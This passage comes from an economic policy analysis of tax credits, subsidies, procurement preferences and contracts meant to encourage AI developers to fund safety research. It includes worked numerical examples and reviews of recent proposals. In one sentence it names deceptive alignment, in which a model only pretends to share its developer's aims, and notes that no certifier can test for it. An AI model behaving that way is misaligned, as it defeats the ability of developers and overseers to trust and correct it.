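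The United States has already had this problem with its general research credit, which dates from 1981. *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes the credit as rewarding spending above a historical baseline, at rates of 11.1 to 15.8 per cent. Until 1989 the baseline was the firm's average research spending over the previous three years. Congress then based it on the firm's past ratio of research to sales and its recent sales, so doing more research this year no longer raises the baseline. The table shows a 25 per cent credit under each kind of baseline, for a developer that expects to claim every year.

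| What the credit pays for | Earned now on an extra dollar | Lost later, in today's money | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All qualifying spending | 25 cents | 0 | 25 cents |
| Spending above last year's | 25 cents | 22.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Spending above the average of the last three years | 25 cents | 20.7 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Spending above a base that current research can't change | 25 cents | 0 | 25 cents |

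A developer could also exploit the second kind of baseline by varying the timing of its spending. It would earn no credit if it spent $40 million every year, but if it alternated between $20 million and $60 million, it would collect $10 million every other year for the same average spending.

A fixed base avoids both problems, but it goes out of date quickly in a young industry. A developer that spent $5 million in the base year and now spends $40 million would earn the credit on nearly all of its spending, including money it would have spent without the credit.

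### Paying users, and taking credits back

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research, along with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. Some fear that regulation would slow American developers and help China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think the tax code can avoid this, because a credit makes safety research more profitable without penalising work on capabilities.

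*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) illustrates the customers' incentive with a 10 per cent tax credit on each token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) that a business buys from a certified AI service. The certificate would cover properties such as robustness to hostile inputs and safeguards against misuse, and the certifier would update its requirements once or twice a year.

For the developer, this works like a fixed price. It gets the same benefit from certification however much it spends to qualify, so it bears every extra dollar of cost. But the size of the benefit depends on its sales, not on the cost of the work. Suppose certification costs $50 million. A developer with sales of $10 billion would bring its customers $1 billion in credits. If it could raise its prices enough to keep half of that, it would earn $500 million for $50 million of work. A developer with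 sales of $200 million would bring its customers only $20 million in credits, so it couldn't cover the cost of certification even if it kept the full amount. The government would overpay the large developer even if it knew exactly what certification costs, so that developer's profit isn't an information rent.

If every leading developer had a certificate, competition would probably pass most of the credit on to customers. The credit would then subsidize AI use in general, although a developer that lost its certificate would still be at a disadvantage. One advantage of the credit is that it would reach foreign developers that sell in the United States. Arbel compares it to tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. However, an appliance's electricity use is easy to measure. One of the properties Arbel wants to certify is resistance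 to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and no certifier has an accepted test for it.

If the government could take credits back, payments would depend partly on results. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, describes a rule requiring a developer to return past benefits if its systems caused a significant safety failure, and to pay tax surcharges for preventable risks. Suppose a developer has collected $50 million in credits over several years. If the $4 million a year spent on care in the earlier example qualifies for the credit, the developer pays $3 million of it and takes care only if an accident would cost it at least $300 million. Losing its past credits would account for $50 million of that cost.

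Because the developer has already received the money, it is more likely to be able to repay it than to pay a large fine. But the amount it could lose grows with the credits it has claimed and doesn't depend on the harm it might do, so a developer that had done no safety research would have no credits to lose.

### Could capability work pass as safety?

Several of the eight areas in the 2025 proposal cover work that serves both safety and capability. A more robust model, or one that is easier to work with, is also a better product. Arbel says the most serious objection to research subsidies is that safety investment is hard to distinguish from general development, and notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable.

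He answers that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially when discovery would damage their reputations. This addresses a developer that wants to spend the subsidy on capabilities, but not the simpler tactic of relabelling, in which the developer carries out a project it had already planned and describes it differently on its tax return.

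Suppose a developer books a $100 million capability project as safety research and claims $25 million. If the IRS rejects the claim, the developer repays the $25 million and typically owes a penalty of 20 per cent, or $5 million. Leaving aside any harm to the developer's reputation, the claim is profitable on average if the chance of rejection is below five in six.

*Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that examiners have become stricter about the existing research credit. That strictness may not help much with a safety credit. For the existing credit, an examiner asks whether the work was research, and capability work usually is. For a safety credit, examiners would have to separate safety research from capability research, which they have never had to do. Arbel and his co-author propose audits and attestation, in which somebody formally vouches for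 the developer's claims. An outsider with access to the project could confirm what the team did, but would still have to guess whether the developer would have done it without the credit. According to Narotzki, the earlier draft accepted that good measures of safety spending do not exist yet, and proposed starting with broad categories that examiners can verify and refining them later.

The requirement to publish may protect the government better than the audit. A developer that has found a cheaper way to train a model won't want to publish it in exchange for a quarter of the project's cost, so it has a reason not to call its most valuable capability work safety research. The protection is weaker if the developer can redact the valuable parts on security grounds. The requirement also discourages claims for real safety research that would give the developer an advantage over its rivals.

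Arbel suggests rewarding that kind of discovery with patents that carry compulsory licences at modest, non-discriminatory royalties. Rivals would pay the inventor only for methods they found useful enough to adopt, and the treasury would pay nothing. However, rivals might find a method useful because it improved performance.

### When subsidies change a race

So far the developer has had no rivals to react to its subsidy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that race to build an advanced system and can each cause a disaster. Every developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the developers' performance. Its performance p and safety s are

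p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing it uses for each purpose, B and A are its productivity in each, and β and α describe how quickly extra computing helps. The number s gives the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so an s of 99 means a 1 per cent chance. The important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more capable.

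If a subsidy leads a developer to double both kinds of computing, its safety odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both one half, a 1 per cent chance of disaster rises to 1.4 per cent if θ is 2 and falls to 0.7 per cent if θ is 0. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the outcome less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β. A government that subsidised computing in general would therefore need to know θ to tell whether it was reducing the danger, and nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier AI.

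Subsidising one developer can also backfire. When θ is not too low, a moderate discount on its computing makes the outcome less safe. If its computing is almost free, though, the rival has practically no chance of winning, so the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety, and the probability of disaster can fall as low as the government likes. This last result assumes a fixed prize for winning. A developer that gained from having advanced AI sooner, even with no competitors, would keep spending on performance. A government that succeeded would also have created a monopoly, and would face the hidden-cost problems of regulating one.

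Which developer to subsidise depends partly on why one is more cautious than the other. In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer does the most good if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two disagree only a little, subsidising the cautious one often makes things worse. When the cautious developer expects to suffer more from a disaster, subsidising its reckless rival is often safer. The rival gains a lead and feels less pressure to cut corners, and the cautious developer will not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

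Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, and did not prove them in general. They also assume that the government and all the developers know each developer's productivity, so no developer earns an information rent.

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work by the same team, compares three more selective policies. An earmarked subsidy lowers the price of inputs to safety research alone. A conditional subsidy covers all of a developer's spending, but only if an auditor certifies that the developer will reach a set level of safety once it has the money. The third policy penalizes developers that miss that level. All three promote safety better than cheap computing that developers can use as they please, and the conditional subsidy and the penalty can be considerably more effective than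 the earmarked subsidy, both in total and per dollar spent.

A subsidy paid only if a developer reaches a safety threshold seems to give a stronger incentive than a tax credit on safety spending. If the subsidy is $20 million, the developer will spend up to $20 million more to reach the threshold. Under a 25 per cent credit earmarked for safety, a developer that cuts its safety spending by $20 million loses only $5 million in credit. But the subsidy needs an auditor who can judge how safe a developer's plans will turn out to be, and the tax credit is attractive largely because it doesn't need one.

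Developers might even welcome the penalty, if it were large enough to stop their rivals from gaining a lead by neglecting safety.

### Who in the supply chain should get the subsidy?

Tsoy's model of competing specialists concerns ordinary failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. The specialists all adapt the same developer's AI model and bear the cost of accidents. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each specialist over a fee. The specialists then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

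Tsoy finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety and require no public money beyond administrative costs, but reduce profits. If the rules are too strict, specialists may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, which favours audits and fines.

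The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. As long as the specialists do some safety training themselves, they top up the developer's work to the level they want. If that level is 10 units and the developer provides 4, each specialist adds 6. If a subsidy persuades the developer to provide 6, each specialist adds only 4 and the total is still 10. The specialists save some duplicated effort, but their customers are no safer. Subsidising the specialists instead would raise the total. When the developer already does so much that the specialists add nothing, only a subsidy to the developer raises the total.

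Even a well-aimed subsidy has a modest effect. If the specialists do almost all of the safety training and accidents are inversely proportional to it, a 25 per cent subsidy raises the amount of training by about 15 per cent. This is about the same increase as when Haykel's developer went from $40 million to $46 million.

Tsoy also finds a reason to support the developer that is unrelated to hidden costs. The developer's safety training benefits every specialist, but the developer bargains with each one separately and recovers only part of what the training is worth to them. It may therefore do less safety training than the specialists would together be willing to pay for. A government could correct this by subsidising the developer and taxing the companies that benefit, which would recover at least some of the subsidy's cost.

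### Contracts and recognition as rewards

Governments can also reward developers through purchasing. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for developers that show leadership in safety. Members would get priority in federal procurement, quicker security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research.

Suppose a federal contract would earn a developer $40 million in profit, and membership raises its chance of winning from 30 to 50 per cent. The developer would then spend up to $8 million to qualify. As with the certificate for users, it would bear the full cost of each additional dollar it spends. The treasury pays nothing directly, but if the preferred developer wins with a bid $10 million higher than an equally good rival's, the government has spent $10 million on safety without recording it. The preference does little for a developer that doesn't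 want government work. Simpler compliance is an odd reward for safety if it relaxes necessary rules, and unnecessary rules should be relaxed for everyone.

Membership would also depend on an official's judgement of what counts as leadership, much as Pentagon award fees did. Arbel cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as evidence of how much federal purchasing matters to a leading developer. An official with that much influence over a company could use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

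Recognition costs even less. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for safety research, awarded to perhaps three organisations a year, and a public ranking of developers. He points to a US workplace safety programme whose members receive a flag and have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. But workplaces generally need a better than average record to join, so the difference may reflect who joins more than what the flag does. Arbel also thinks prestige is hard to fake, but a public ranking would have to rely on some measure of safety, and developers could train for that measure as they can for any other test.

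### Rewarding a move away from risky research

In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed a different kind of incentive in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They were responding to employees of AI companies who had asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Under their plan, the government would first specify when AI research done by AI systems becomes likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed that threshold, the government would give it an incentive to move resources out of the riskiest research. Those resources could go to making further automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and they present most of their recommendations as preparation.

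If the incentive were a payment for each unit of resources moved, the government would have to know what the developer had planned to do. Suppose it pays $2 for each hour of chip time that a developer takes out of risky research. A developer that had planned to use 30 million hours could claim that it had planned to use 50 million, still use 30 million, and collect $40 million. It might also start risky projects to be paid for stopping them. A developer that had stayed away from such research would get nothing, which conflicts with one of the plan's criteria, that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers.

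A charge of $2 for each hour of risky research would give the developer the same incentive to move each hour away from it. The government would need to measure only what the developer did, and would raise money instead of spending it. Whether it charges or pays, the government would need a working definition of risky research. Metering chips would not be enough, because an AI agent that designs training experiments and one that answers a customer's questions can run on the same chips in much the same way.

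The government would also need much information from inside the companies. Fist and colleagues want developers to voluntarily publish how far they have automated their research, and would reserve legal requirements for matters such as risk management and incident reports. Voluntary publication may be enough for public debate, but a government that paid or charged by the hour would need records it could audit.

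### An illustration: protecting model weights

None of these proposals is a menu of contracts in Laffont and Tirole's sense. A menu requires a job that an inspector can verify, and protecting a model's weights from theft is one of the better candidates. The regulator could define the job as upgrading security enough that a hired team of attackers, with a fixed time and budget and some inside knowledge, fails to copy the weights. The following figures are invented for illustration, in millions of dollars.

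Suppose the upgrade costs a developer either 100 or 116 before any effort to save money, with equal probability, and effort costs the same as in the running example. The upgrade would also make the developer's own property safer, which is worth 20 to it, so the regulator can pay 20 less than the full cost. To minimise its payments using linear contracts, the regulator would offer a choice between a fixed price of 73.2 and a fee of 2.8 plus 80 per cent of audited cost.

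| Developer | Contract it chooses | Cost share (b) | Audited cost | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost (type 100) | Fixed price | 1 | 80 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| High-cost (type 116) | Fee plus 80% of cost | 0.2 | 112 | 92.4 | 0 |

The regulator pays 82.8 on average. It would pay 86 with a single fixed price that both developers would accept, and 88 if it reimbursed the cost less the 20. The low-cost developer would also make 3.2 on the cost-sharing contract, while the high-cost developer would lose 12.8 on the fixed price.

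As with padded costs, the regulator should concentrate its audits on the high-cost developer, which would recover 80 cents of each dollar of unrelated work it charged to the contract. Cost sharing also reduces the developer's loss if the regulator underestimates its costs. If the high-cost type turned out to be 120 instead of 116, the developer would lose 0.8 with cost sharing, compared with 4 on a fixed price of 86.

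Even a good team of attackers could not observe some of the developer's care, such as how thoroughly it vets its staff. If that care has the same cost and effect on risk as in the earlier example, a developer on a fixed price takes it only if a theft would cost the developer at least 400. A company whose main product is the model could easily lose that much if a competitor obtained a copy. A fixed price is therefore less dangerous for weight security than for precautions that protect only other people. The incentive to take care would weaken as a model neared replacement, when its weights would be worth less to the developer but criminals could still misuse them.

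The illustration assumes several facts that a regulator would first have to find out. Security firms that do similar work for banks or defence contractors could suggest a range of costs. The value of protection to the developer, set at 20 here, is harder to estimate, because the developer knows it better than anyone and has a strong incentive to understate it. If the true figure were 40, the regulator would overpay by 20, over six times the rent in the table.

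### Why pay firms that can afford it?

Ordering a developer to do the same work would cost the treasury nothing. For Haykel's developer, the 25 per cent credit cost the treasury $11.5 million and produced $6 million of extra research. The developer valued each extra dollar of that research at between 75 cents and a dollar, so the $6 million was worth about $5.2 million to it. An order to spend $46 million would therefore have produced the same research and left the developer only about $0.8 million worse off than with neither the credit nor the order.

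The order would also give the developer much less reason to relabel its work. The developer would save about $0.8 million by passing off $6 million of capability work as safety work, while under the credit the mislabelled $100 million project brought in $25 million.

Arbel replies that the credit is meant to change how developers spend their money, not to help them find it. He compares it to the tax credit in the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged pharmaceutical companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies could already afford the research, but it wasn't the best use of their next dollar until the credit lowered its cost. Over the following decades, regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. A research director at an AI company might respond the same way when deciding where to assign the next team of engineers.

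This is a good answer to the claim that subsidies can't influence rich companies. But it does not show that a subsidy is better than an order, because an order would also change where the engineers go. Safety research also lacks the clear regulatory endpoints that, as Narotzki points out, medicines have. Those endpoints let the public tell whether a company that claimed the credit ended up with a treatment that works.

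The credit's one advantage over the order is that the government needs to know less. To order $46 million of research, it must know that this developer would otherwise spend $40 million and that the next few million would be useful. Ordering every developer to spend the same amount would require too much of some and no extra research from others. With a credit, each developer expands the research it thinks most worthwhile. That matters most for research whose results nobody can specify, since a regulator can't order a discovery the way it can order a company to install an alarm.

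Whether this advantage is worth the money depends on how much weight the government gives the developer's gain. If each dollar of public funds costs the economy 30 cents to raise, raising $11.5 million costs $3.45 million. The extra research also costs $0.8 million more than it is worth to the developer, which brings the total to about $4.25 million. A government that counted the developer's gain in full would therefore need each extra dollar of research to bring other people about 70 cents of benefit, which useful safety research could easily do. A government that gave the gain no weight would count the full $11.5 million plus the cost of raising it, and would need about $2.50 of benefit per dollar. If the developer also claimed for the mislabelled project, the required benefits would rise to about $2 and $8 per dollar, respectively.

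Arbel also makes a political argument for a credit. He wrote in April 2026 that Congress had little interest in mandates and that the industry opposed them, whereas legislators could support a credit without voting to restrict American companies. Better tests and practices developed with a credit could later become the basis for binding rules. This argument applies more to the US federal government than to California or the European Union, which already require some safety work without paying for it. Even at the federal level, developers that received a credit would have a reason to lobby for keeping it after a workable standard existed. The ten-year limit in the 2025 proposal would at least make Congress vote again.
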